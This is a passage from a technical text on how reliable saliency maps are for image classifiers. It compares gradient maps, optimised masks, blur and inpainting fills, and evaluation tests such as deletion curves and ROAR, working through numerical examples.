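The best preservation mask keeps only region 1 or only region 2, which gives an objective of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, compared with −0.5 for keeping both. If the mask can take values between 0 and 1, keeping half of each region also gives −0.7, so a soft preservation mask could show both regions faintly.

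Gradient descent that starts from the intact picture stays there, as in the earlier example of a stuck search. Fading region 3 doesn't help, because it lowers the output by less than it adds to the penalty. Fading both redundant regions together raises the objective from 1.0 to 1.2 at the halfway point, then lowers it to 0.5. A search that starts with everything blurred has no such barrier, and it restores region 3 while leaving regions 1 and 2 blurred. Averaging gradients, as Qi and colleagues do, is another way past the barrier.

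Averaging the mask gradient along the straight path from a blank baseline gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The gradient for each of regions 1 and 2 is 0.9 over the first half of the path and zero over the second half. Their two values add up to 0.9, which is how much the output falls when both regions are removed. But removing region 1 alone leaves the output unchanged, whereas its value implies a fall of 0.45.

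Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion is also an average of slopes, along a path on which only the occluded input fades. For region 1, the slope is zero along that whole path, so occluding one region at a time gives (0, 0, 0.1), the same as the gradient. Removing regions instead of measuring slopes doesn't solve the problem if each removal covers only one of the redundant regions. This could explain an example in which Ancona and colleagues slid grey patches of different sizes over a photograph, and only the larger patches produced a map focused on the main subject.

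One experiment showed what looks like redundancy in a network that reads handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, Integrated Gradients marked the empty space in the middle, while occluding single pixels did not. Removing pixels in the order given by the occlusion map lowered the network's output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients map lowered it more. This may be because no single pixel in the middle matters much while its neighbours are there, but removing several together does. This is only one picture, but the crossover is what we would expect from redundant evidence.

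### Evidence that works only together

Now suppose that the network needs both regions, so that F = m₁·m₂. At the intact picture, the mask gradient is 1 for each region. It correctly predicts a fall of 1 when one region goes. When both go, it predicts a fall of 2, to an impossible output of −1 if F is a probability, whereas the true fall is 1. If the mask removes a share d₁ of the first region and d₂ of the second, the output is

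(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 1 − d₁ − d₂ + d₁·d₂

The gradient's prediction includes every term except the last, which is the interaction between the regions. With 10% of each region removed, the predicted output is 0.80 and the true output is 0.81. With half of each region removed, the predicted output is 0 and the true output is 0.25.

As in the earlier search on this function, the deletion mask removes only one of the two regions. At λ = 0.2, removing one region gives an objective of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for removing both. The preservation mask keeps both regions, so only that mask agrees with the gradient map in this example.

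Redundancy and joint evidence produce errors in opposite directions. Removing two redundant regions together lowers the output by 0.9 more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, while removing two regions that work only together lowers it by 1 less than the corresponding sum. A photograph can contain both kinds of evidence, for example if a network needs the handlebar and either wheel to recognise a bicycle. The errors can then partly cancel, so a gradient that predicts the effect of one large removal well may still fail on smaller ones.

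### Competing classes

Suppose region A supports the target class, whose score is 4·m_A, and region B supports a rival, whose score is 9·m_B. A third class always has a score of 0. With both regions intact, the target's probability is

P = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁹ + 1) = 0.0067

The derivative of this probability is 0.027 for m_A and −0.060 for m_B. Blurring B raises the probability to e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or 0.965, whereas extrapolating from the derivative gives a rise of only about 0.060, to 0.067. The slope is small at the intact picture because the rival has almost all the probability, and it steepens sharply as the rival's score falls.

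| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the target's score | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient of the target's probability | 0.027 | −0.060 |
| Absolute value of that gradient | 0.027 | 0.060 |
| Target's probability after blurring the region | 0.0001 | 0.965 |

The signed gradient of the probability has the right sign for both regions but the wrong size. A map of absolute values discards the sign. It marks B more than twice as strongly as A, so someone reading it as evidence for the target would pick the wrong region. Ancona and colleagues left the plain gradient map out of their comparison because absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

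A map of the target's class score correctly leaves B unmarked, because B has no effect on that score, but it doesn't show why the rival scores higher. One way to include B is to explain the difference between the two scores, 4·m_A − 9·m_B. This difference is linear, so its gradient correctly predicts a rise from −5 to 4 when B is removed.

The masks also depend on the objective. At λ = 0.1, the deletion mask for the target is blank because no removal can lower the probability by more than 0.0067. The preservation mask keeps A and removes B, which gives an objective of 0.1 − 0.965 = −0.865, compared with 0.193 for keeping both. The objective is lower partly because the mask removes the rival's evidence, which could also have happened in the whistle and collie images.

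The softmax can also cause a large prediction error on its own. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), measure how far the target class is ahead of or behind all the other classes combined. In the example with A and B, the gradient of the log-odds predicts that removing B will raise them by 9.0, and the true rise is 8.3. Most of the error in the predicted probability therefore comes from converting scores into probabilities.

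The same conversion also makes the gradient of the probability small when a class is almost certain. When Fong and Vedaldi's mask reduced the flute's probability from 0.9973 to 0.0007, the log-odds fell by about 13.2. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is P(1 − P), which was 0.0027 before blurring. Even if the log-odds had fallen in exact proportion to the blur, extrapolating from the initial gradient would have given a drop in probability of only 0.036, compared with the actual drop of 0.997.

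This kind of saturation doesn't change which pixels a gradient map ranks highest. For a given picture, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by P(1 − P), which is the same for every pixel, so both gradients show the same pattern. Saturation can still stop a mask search, because a very small slope may not outweigh the penalty for removing a pixel.

### Gradients that change abruptly

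A gradient can also mislead when the output is almost a straight line. The function F(m) = m + 0.01·sin(1000m) never differs from m by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. At m = 1 the slope is about 6.6, so the gradient predicts that removing the region will lower the output by 6.6, when it actually lowers it by 1.01. An optimised mask is less sensitive to these ripples than a gradient at one point, because a larger step averages them out.

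Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how such variation can arise in ReLU networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They built networks with one number as input, one as output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which one value gives no information about the next.

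The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every neuron on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume two "typical" inputs that each activate half the neurons in every layer, with a quarter of the neurons active for both. Half the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input has a 1/2^L chance of being active for the second. The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after 10 layers.

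In a residual network, skip connections add each layer's input to its output, so the correlation falls more slowly. In the simplest version it falls as (3/4)^L, to 0.056 after 10 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues predict that with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the correlation is 0.1 after 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1.

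These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Two nearly identical photographs also share far more active neurons than the typical inputs in their analysis do. Their theory therefore shows how depth can produce erratic gradients, but not how erratic a trained classifier's gradients are. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence for trained networks, having found that derivatives vary strongly between pictures that look identical. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still averages about 50 noisy copies to suppress such variation, and leaves open whether the variation reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

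### How far linearity extends in trained networks

Training seems to move many of the bends in a ReLU network away from the data. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that linear regions migrate late in training from the data points towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If so, the gradient may stay the same over a longer distance around an ordinary picture. But a deletion mask is meant to push the picture towards or across that boundary, where the gradient would change more often.

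Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, measured how far the linear description holds. They tested nine ImageNet encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Six were trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and three had random weights. They moved each picture a distance η in 2,048 random directions and calculated

r = mean squared change in the features / mean squared change predicted by the derivatives

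They repeated this at 17 distances from 0.01 to 100. In every trained encoder, the ratio stayed near 1 at the shortest distances, then rose to a peak and fell. Neither the random encoders nor the classifiers trained on shuffled labels or pure noise had a comparable peak, so the pattern seems to come from learning real structure in the data.

A ratio above 1 means the features change more than the derivatives predict. This fits the idea that evidence can matter for large changes even if the slope at the original picture is small. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small harmful changes, moved the peak 10 to 30 times further out. It did so mainly by reducing the predicted squared change about 2,000-fold, and so the predicted change about 45-fold.

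If blurring a fifth of a 224 by 224 colour picture changes the values there by about 0.1, the picture moves a distance of about 17, which is well into the upper part of the range that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested. But they used random noise, which affects a picture very differently from blur, and they measured features instead of class scores. Their ratio also compares only the size of the change, so it can equal 1 even if the features move in an unexpected direction.

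In a smaller experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures, the peak mostly grew when the test pictures were blurred and shrank when the network was trained on blurred ones. A mask search computes its gradients on partly blurred pictures, so a network trained only on sharp photographs may be further from linear during the search than at the start. This inference is tentative because the experiment blurred whole pictures.

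Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, predicted how small rotations and shifts of an image change a network's margin, the difference between its scores for two classes. These edits change the image nonlinearly, as variable-width blur does. When a rotated or shifted pixel falls between grid points, the software interpolates between its neighbours, and the rate of change depends on which way the pixel moved. If a rotation and a shift each move a pixel one unit in opposite directions, the pixel stays in place, but adding their separate effects can count two units of movement.

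Bounja and Sakat corrected for this by calculating the joint movement. The correction reduced the typical error by about 83% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNetV2 when they replaced the network with its gradient, but by only 40% and 43% when they measured the error against the network's actual margins. The difference suggests that much of the remaining error came from the network's nonlinearity.

They also used the corrected margins to predict whether ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, would change its top class. Over 16,384 transformed pictures made from 256 originals, the error rate fell from 11.97% to 10.23%. It was slightly lower, at 10.00%, when they measured the response to small test movements instead of calculating it from the gradient. How good these error rates are depends on how often the transformations changed the top class, because always predicting "no change" also gives a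 low error rate when changes are rare.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measured the infidelity of maps for a network that detects AI-generated pictures. Infidelity is high when the effects a map predicts are far from the actual effects of changing the picture. On 184 images, Integrated Gradients scored 3.31 and two relatives of Grad-CAM scored 2.14 and 1.22, while maps with the same value everywhere scored about 1.1 to 1.2. The Integrated Gradients result is the most striking because that method is designed to divide up an actual change in the output. Faint noise (standard deviation 0.03) also changed the ranking of the pixels almost arbitrarily. A detector of this kind may rely on fine texture more than an ordinary object classifier does, so its gradients could be unusually unstable.

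## When the optimised mask misleads

An optimised mask is based on the network's response to large edits, so it avoids the errors of extrapolating from a gradient. But the search covers so many possible masks that it can find one that changes the output by adding an unnatural pattern to the image instead of removing evidence. The result also depends on what fills the removed region, where the search starts and how long it runs.

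### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two such artefacts. For a photograph of an espresso cup, they let the search combine blur, a constant colour and noise to lower the probabilities of the top five classes. The resulting mask had intricate swirls along the cup's rim, and GoogLeNet no longer classified the picture correctly. The other photograph has a pole in the middle, which *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* identifies as a maypole. Here the search could use only a constant colour, and it left the pole intact but put sharp-edged marks in the sky. Anyone who read this mask as a saliency map would conclude that the network recognises a maypole by the sky around it.

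The search can lower the class score substantially by masking scattered pixels in a patch of sky, even if the patch as a whole is no evidence for the class. Suppose the patch has 64 by 64 pixels, and half of them, scattered at random, each add 0.01 to the score while the rest each subtract 0.01. Removing the whole patch changes nothing, because the contributions cancel. But a speckled mask that removes only the 2,048 pixels that raise the score lowers it by about 20, which can be enough to change the classification.

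Each of these contributions is roughly the gradient times the difference between the original pixel and its replacement, so their size depends on the fill. In a smooth sky, the blurred copy is almost identical to the original, which keeps the contributions small. Grey or noise can differ from the sky a lot, so the contributions can be larger. This fits Fong and Vedaldi's observation that constant colours and noise produce artefacts more easily than blur does. The maypole example used the same penalty weights as their final method, so the penalties alone evidently didn't prevent the problem with a constant fill.

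Adversarial attacks also add up small effects over many pixels. A mask can only move each pixel towards the fill, but it can move it much further than an imperceptible attack would. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use this comparison to explain why they saw more artefacts in deletion masks than in preservation masks. A deletion search can succeed by raising any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, which it can do in many ways, whereas a preservation search has to keep one particular class high, which is harder to do by accident.

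Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts are informative, because the network does respond to them. However, pictures with such patterns almost never occur in normal use. A mask of this kind therefore correctly shows how the network responds to one strange edit, but it misleads readers about how the network recognises maypoles.

### What the safeguards cost

The coarse grid, the smoothness penalty and the jitter all make it harder to pick out individual pixels. In the sky example, if the mask has to treat each 8 by 8 block as one unit, most of the contributions within a block cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.08 in either direction. Removing only the helpful blocks then lowers the score by about 2 instead of 20. If jitter shifts the picture by one pixel and the contributions move with it, the speckled mask covers a random mixture of helpful and harmful pixels, so its expected effect is zero.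 Shifting the picture by up to 3 pixels hardly changes the effect of a mask over a whole object.

These safeguards make artefacts less likely but don't exclude them, since the coarse mask in this example still produces a drop of 2. They also limit the detail a mask can show. If Fong and Vedaldi's search sets one grid cell to 0 and leaves the others at 1, smoothing the enlarged mask reduces the removal at the centre of that cell to about 33%. Removing 97% at the centre takes a three-by-three block of cells, or 24 by 24 pixels.

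With hard edges, this block has a penalty of about 0.12, again more than the penalty for blurring the entire picture. The search can reduce the penalty by softening the edges, but this widens the region further and makes the method even worse at handling small objects. Weaker penalties or a finer grid would show more detail but would also make artefacts more likely.

### Blur leaves evidence behind

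Gaussian blur removes fine detail much more thoroughly than coarse detail. When the blur has a width of 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45%, and at 100 pixels they keep 82%. The average colour of a large region barely changes. A network that recognises a class by its colour or broad outline can therefore still recognise it after the blur.

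Agarwal and Nguyen measured this on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation network to outline each bird, replaced the bird with one of four fills, and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the result.

| Content of the bird region | Still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Generated background | 8.9 |
| Random noise | 4.4 |

Some of the remaining accuracy could come from the surroundings, since certain birds usually appear near water or on branches. But the surroundings are the same in every row, so the large gap between blur and the other fills suggests that the blurred birds still contained usable evidence. Noise may have removed the bird most completely, or it may have added a pattern that pushed the network towards other classes, and the low accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

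Evidence that survives the blur can make a deletion mask spread far beyond the object and a preservation mask look too small. Blur can also raise a class's probability, as it did for the goldfish and swimming trunks in Rosenzweig and colleagues' photographs.

Edited pictures also differ from anything in the training data. If the probability falls, we can't be sure whether the cause is the missing content or the unusual picture. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out scattered parts of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. They also examined 100,000 pictures with random regions greyed out, made from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of them to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). These results are for grey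 fills. Blur probably causes less trouble because it adds no sharp edges, but it still produces combinations of sharp and smooth regions that are rare in ordinary training photographs.

### Generated content as the fill

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content, based on the pixels around it. With an inpainter, the search can replace a bird with branches and sky instead of a bird-shaped blur. Chang and colleagues describe the aim as an average over everything that might have been in the region r, given the rest of the picture:

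p(c | rest) = average of p(c | rest, x_r) over plausible contents x_r

Their method, FIDO, also changes the search. It gives each pixel a probability of removal, starting at 0.5. At every step it draws a batch of on-or-off masks from these probabilities, has the generative model fill the holes, and runs the classifier on the completed pictures. It then adjusts the probabilities to preserve or suppress the class with a small region. The search takes 300 batches, or about a minute per picture on one graphics card. Because the masks vary from draw to draw, a pattern that needs one exact combination of pixels should have less influence. (The printed penalties only make sense if a mask value of 1 means "removed", although the mixing formula in the same paper uses 1 for "keep".)

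Chang and colleagues compared six ways to fill the masked region: the average colour, blur, noise, a local average of the surrounding pixels, and two neural inpainters. On 1,971 ImageNet pictures, the stronger inpainter left the smallest share of the saliency map outside the labelled box around the object. They treat this share as a measure of artefacts, but that measure would count the spoon beside the chocolate sauce as an artefact even though the network depends on it.

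They also replaced pixels in order of saliency on 1,533 pictures and measured how many it took to suppress the class. Maps made with the strongest inpainter needed the fewest, but the test favours those maps because it used the same inpainter to replace the pixels. Maps made with the local average and the other inpainter also did better than maps made with average colour, blur or noise, which is more convincing.

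Agarwal and Nguyen tried to separate the effect of the fill from the effect of the search. Their simplified search starts with the intact image and removes two grid cells at a time, choosing those with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance. They ran it first with blur as the fill and then with an inpainter. For the deletion scores, they set pixels to grey in the order given by the map. Lower numbers are better in every column. Places365 is a dataset of scenes.

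| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet (%) | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's search, blur | 29.35 | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
| Simplified search, blur | 24.40 | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| Simplified search, inpainter | 24.03 | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO, inpainter | 27.90 | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |

Nearly all of the improvement in localisation came from the simpler search, and the inpainter added only 0.37 percentage points. The inpainter improved the deletion scores more than the simpler search did, and it also made the simplified search less sensitive to the size of the mask grid. In a preliminary experiment, however, adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's original search didn't make the maps more accurate, so a better fill doesn't seem to make up for an unstable search.

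### What the inpainter adds

An inpainter has learned which things usually appear together, and these correlations can affect the explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs a, the value of one region, and ignores b, the value of another. In ordinary photographs a and b are always equal. Their shared value is 1 in this picture and averages 0.5 across photographs.

| Region removed | Output with a fill of zero | Output with an ideal inpainter |
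|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 on average |

Suppose a classifier uses only region a of an image, and an inpainter can reconstruct a from region b. If deleted regions are filled with zeros, the deletion mask correctly marks only a. If they are filled by the inpainter, removing a alone has no effect, because the inpainter restores it from b. The deletion mask then has to remove both regions, and a preservation mask can keep b alone, even though the classifier ignores b. The resulting map shows which regions carry information about the class rather than which regions the classifier uses.

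Real inpainters do something similar. When a patch covered only part of the freight car, Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter completed the car. The result is plausible, but it hides any dependence of the classifier on the covered part. On 50 photographs of birds, they also used the inpainter to generate the background from the bird alone. It added feathers and beaks, so the supposedly empty background contained new evidence for the class.

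Agarwal and Nguyen therefore prefer deletion, where the inpainter continues a background, the task it was built for. Chang and colleagues prefer preservation because they found fewer artefacts with it. Both have a reasonable case, since the first concerns the inpainter's weaknesses and the second the classifier's. FIDO's worse results in the table don't show which objective is better, because the two methods also differ in their search.

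### Different runs and settings

*Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* looks for regions that raise a class's probability when blurred. With only the area and smoothness penalties, repeated runs on the same picture produced clearly different masks. The paper suggests that the softmax causes this, because it makes the class's probability depend on the other classes' scores too.

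The paper tests two extra penalties, one that discourages changes in the average score of the other classes and one that discourages changes in the target's own score. For a picture with the class "mobile home", the mask made with the first penalty marked the windows, and the mask made with the second marked parts of a truck. The paper reports that both penalties gave consistent masks from run to run, but it shows only examples and no measure of agreement. The first penalty controls only an average, so one class's score could still fall if others rose.

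Bansal and colleagues tested Fong and Vedaldi's search on 1,735 ImageNet pictures, using blur widths of 5, 10 and 30 pixels and 10, 150, 300 and 450 steps. In a picture of a match, the mask became more scattered as the blur widened. The maps also depended strongly on the number of steps. A map is expected to look unfinished after 10 steps, but a difference between 300 and 450 steps would mean that the usual search stops before it has settled. Bansal and colleagues started from random masks rather than Fong and Vedaldi's central disc, so the seed could have affected their results more.

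The masks were much steadier for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes, so some of the instability must come from the network being explained, not only from the search. Bansal and colleagues illustrated this with the two pictures that showed the largest differences between the networks, so their examples exaggerate the typical effect. The steadier network was also less accurate, at 56% on ImageNet compared with 76% for the other network.

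Retraining the network can change the masks too. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* describes an experiment with networks that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The search increased the grey matter in a scan, rather than blurring it, until the network classified the patient as healthy. The same network was trained five times, with equally good performance but different average masks. The five trained networks may have learned to use different regions, so the masks could differ without being wrong. However, a mask from one network is weak evidence about the disease itself.

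### A change of fill in flood maps

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) show how much the fill can matter even without a search. They trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images, using a dataset of about 450 images. They then replaced small patches one at a time and measured how much the probability of water changed in the rest of the predicted water area. A patch has positive relevance if replacing it lowers that probability, and negative relevance if replacing it raises it.

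They tested five fills: the lowest value in the radar channel, the average background value, a random value based on the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. For a group of scenes with wide rivers, three of them gave these results:

| Fill | Relevance of water | Relevance of background |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | Mostly positive | Mostly positive, and higher |
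| Average background value | Positive | Negative |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive |

The last two rows show opposite results for the same network and scenes, and the fills explain much of the difference. Water looks dark on radar, so filling land with the lowest value adds false evidence of water. The average background value makes a patch of river look like land. Shuffling keeps all the brightness values but destroys edges and texture. In a task with only two classes, no content is neutral, so removing evidence for one class easily creates evidence for the other.

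Schlegel and Hänsch also removed regions in order of relevance and measured how quickly the water predictions deteriorated. No single fill gave the most faithful maps in every group of scenes. For the wide rivers, the map based on the average background value did well: the water detection score fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the regions were removed. But the test also replaced water with the average background value, so it probably favoured that map. They had first tried using noise for the test, but this failed because the network classified the noisy regions as water.

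Because the experiment used fixed patches and radar images, which differ greatly from photographs, it doesn't tell us how often optimised blur masks would reverse in this way. It is still good evidence that a map shows the model's response to a particular replacement, and that "removing" a region can mean different things.

### When several masks are correct

Shitole and colleagues found that many pictures have several sufficient regions, so two preservation runs can produce different masks and both be correct. The "mobile home" picture may be a similar case, since blurring either the windows or the truck could raise the probability.

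The final loss helps to distinguish redundancy from a poor search. If two runs with the same settings end at losses of 0.20 and 0.45, the second run missed a better mask. If both end at 0.20 with different regions, the objective has at least two good solutions. Both could still be artefacts, so it helps to check whether each mask keeps its effect with a different fill and after a small shift of the image. If both masks pass these checks, both are worth reporting.

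Averaging the masks from several runs to get a stable map can produce a mask that is worse than any of them. Suppose the network needs both of two regions, so that its output is a·b, where a and b are the fractions of each region left intact. The loss is this output plus a penalty of 0.2 per region removed. Removing either region gives an output of 0 and a loss of 0.2. The average of these two masks removes half of each region, which gives an output of 0.25 and a loss of 0.45. The averaged map could also lead a reader to think that both regions must be removed, when removing one is enough.

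### What gradient maps avoid

The plain gradient needs no fill, starting mask or stopping rule. For a given network, picture and output, it has one value at each pixel, except at the rare points where the slope is undefined, so anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same map. This is an advantage when a result has to be reproducible. The gradient also can't produce swirls on a cup, because it doesn't edit the picture.

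A gradient map can change almost completely when the picture changes slightly. Bansal and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks was at most about 0.03, which means the noise almost entirely changed the ranking of pixels in their maps.

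Methods that make gradient maps less noisy reintroduce some of the choices. SmoothGrad needs a noise level and a number of samples, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, which plays a similar role to a fill. Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of SmoothGrad samples, an ordinary ResNet's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the adversarially trained ResNet's plain gradient maps, although neither network had changed.

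A reproducible map can still be wrong. When two regions are redundant, the plain gradient leaves both blank on every run, while a mask search may mark a different one each time. The disagreement between the masks is then useful because it can reveal the redundancy, which the gradient map doesn't show.

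## Judging maps by removing or keeping pixels

Researchers often compare saliency maps by editing a picture's pixels in the order each map ranks them and recording how the network's output changes. These tests don't require anyone to decide which parts of the picture the network should rely on, but their results depend heavily on the editing method.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*, and Qi and colleagues later used them for I-GOS. The deletion test removes pixels and the insertion test restores them, starting with the most salient. Each score is the area under the resulting curve of class probability, so a good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

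Here are deletion curves for three imaginary maps of one picture:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Map C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 |

Each strip's area is its width, 0.25, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. Map A's strips have areas of 0.15, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.2375. This total is the average probability over the whole removal. Maps B and C have the same total area, even though removing pixels in C's order lowers the probability mostly at the start and B's order lowers it mostly later.

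The deletion test sets removed pixels to zero, while the insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid a plain canvas for insertion because the outline of the restored region can look like an object. For example, an oval patch on grey might look like a balloon. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

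The two scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that a finer grid improved its method's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Deleting the pixels that a sharp map ranks highest quickly breaks the classification, whereas inserting those that a more spread-out map ranks highest restores more of the secondary evidence. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had by far the best insertion score on 100 ImageNet pictures, at 0.50 compared with 0.27 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients had the better deletion score, at 0.029 compared with 0.044 for RISE.

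*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the original picture and tests the network on pictures close to it. The first few steps do stay close to the original, but the area under the deletion curve also includes results for pictures with half or nearly all of their pixels missing.

### Scoring a mask by its own objective

A deletion test that uses blur, as Qi and colleagues' test did, measures almost exactly what Fong and Vedaldi's search minimises. This gives their masks an advantage over gradient maps, which are not optimised for the test.

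A good score on such a test shows that the search worked. This is useful for comparing two searches with the same objective, but it is weak evidence that a mask describes the network better than a gradient map does. An artefact can also score well, as the speckled mask in the earlier sky example shows. That mask could suppress the class by removing only about 4% of a 224 by 224 image, so its deletion score with the same fill would be close to perfect.

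Testing a mask with a different fill from the one used to find it makes the test more independent of the search. *What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, which searches for a small region that preserves the network's output when mostly blurred content replaces the rest. Across ten pictures, the average class probability with only the masked region kept was 0.934 on a blurred background and 0.682 on a grey one. The probability for a coucal, a kind of bird, fell from 1.000 to 0.261, while the probability for a carousel hardly changed.

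The paper attributes the difference to coarse context that remains in the blur. The unfamiliar grey background may also have disrupted the network, and the two probabilities are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the coucal mask looks perfect or poor depending on whether the test uses a fill like the one used in the search.

### Retraining on the edited pictures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of evidence from the effect of unfamiliar-looking pictures by training new networks on edited ones. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

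1. Make a saliency map for every training and test picture, using the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most salient pixels in every picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy means a better map.

They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels. The results for random removal show why they thought retraining was necessary. With a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures replaced, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore happened because the pictures looked unfamiliar to the original network, not because they lacked information.

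The same problem appeared in a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell fairly quickly if they didn't retrain the model, so this ranking looked reasonable. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

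On three image datasets, removing the pixels marked by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backprop lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two of its variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did much better. Hooker and colleagues didn't test optimised masks. At I-GOS's 5.7 seconds per picture, computing masks for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take about 85 days on one graphics card, before any retraining.

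ROAR measures how much information about the labels a new network can still find in the edited dataset, whereas a saliency map shows which pixels the original network relies on. Suppose the original network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, and the map correctly marks the spoon. A new network trained on images with the spoons removed may learn to use the jar instead. If it does, its accuracy hardly falls, and the map gets a poor score even though it was right about the original network.

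Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test uses a different model and that redundant evidence can hide the effect of a removal. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. A control experiment in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) weakens this argument. They removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% with the scattered pixels removed and 28.2% with the rectangle removed. Neither method used information about the original network, so the difference in accuracy must come from the shape of the removed region.

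### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on that side. A new network trained on the edited pictures can then learn the answer from the position of the hole, and accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

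They describe this leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the set of removed pixels and x′ the edited picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the class information in the edited picture, which largely determines the retrained accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the removed region. The last term subtracts the part of that shape information that can't be recovered from the edited picture. With a constant fill, a network can detect almost exactly which pixels are missing, so the last term is close to zero and almost none of the shape information is subtracted.

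The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a network that saw only the shapes of the removed regions reached almost 80% accuracy for one type of map, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps so that they are harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes an average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours weighted 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on one another, so the method solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

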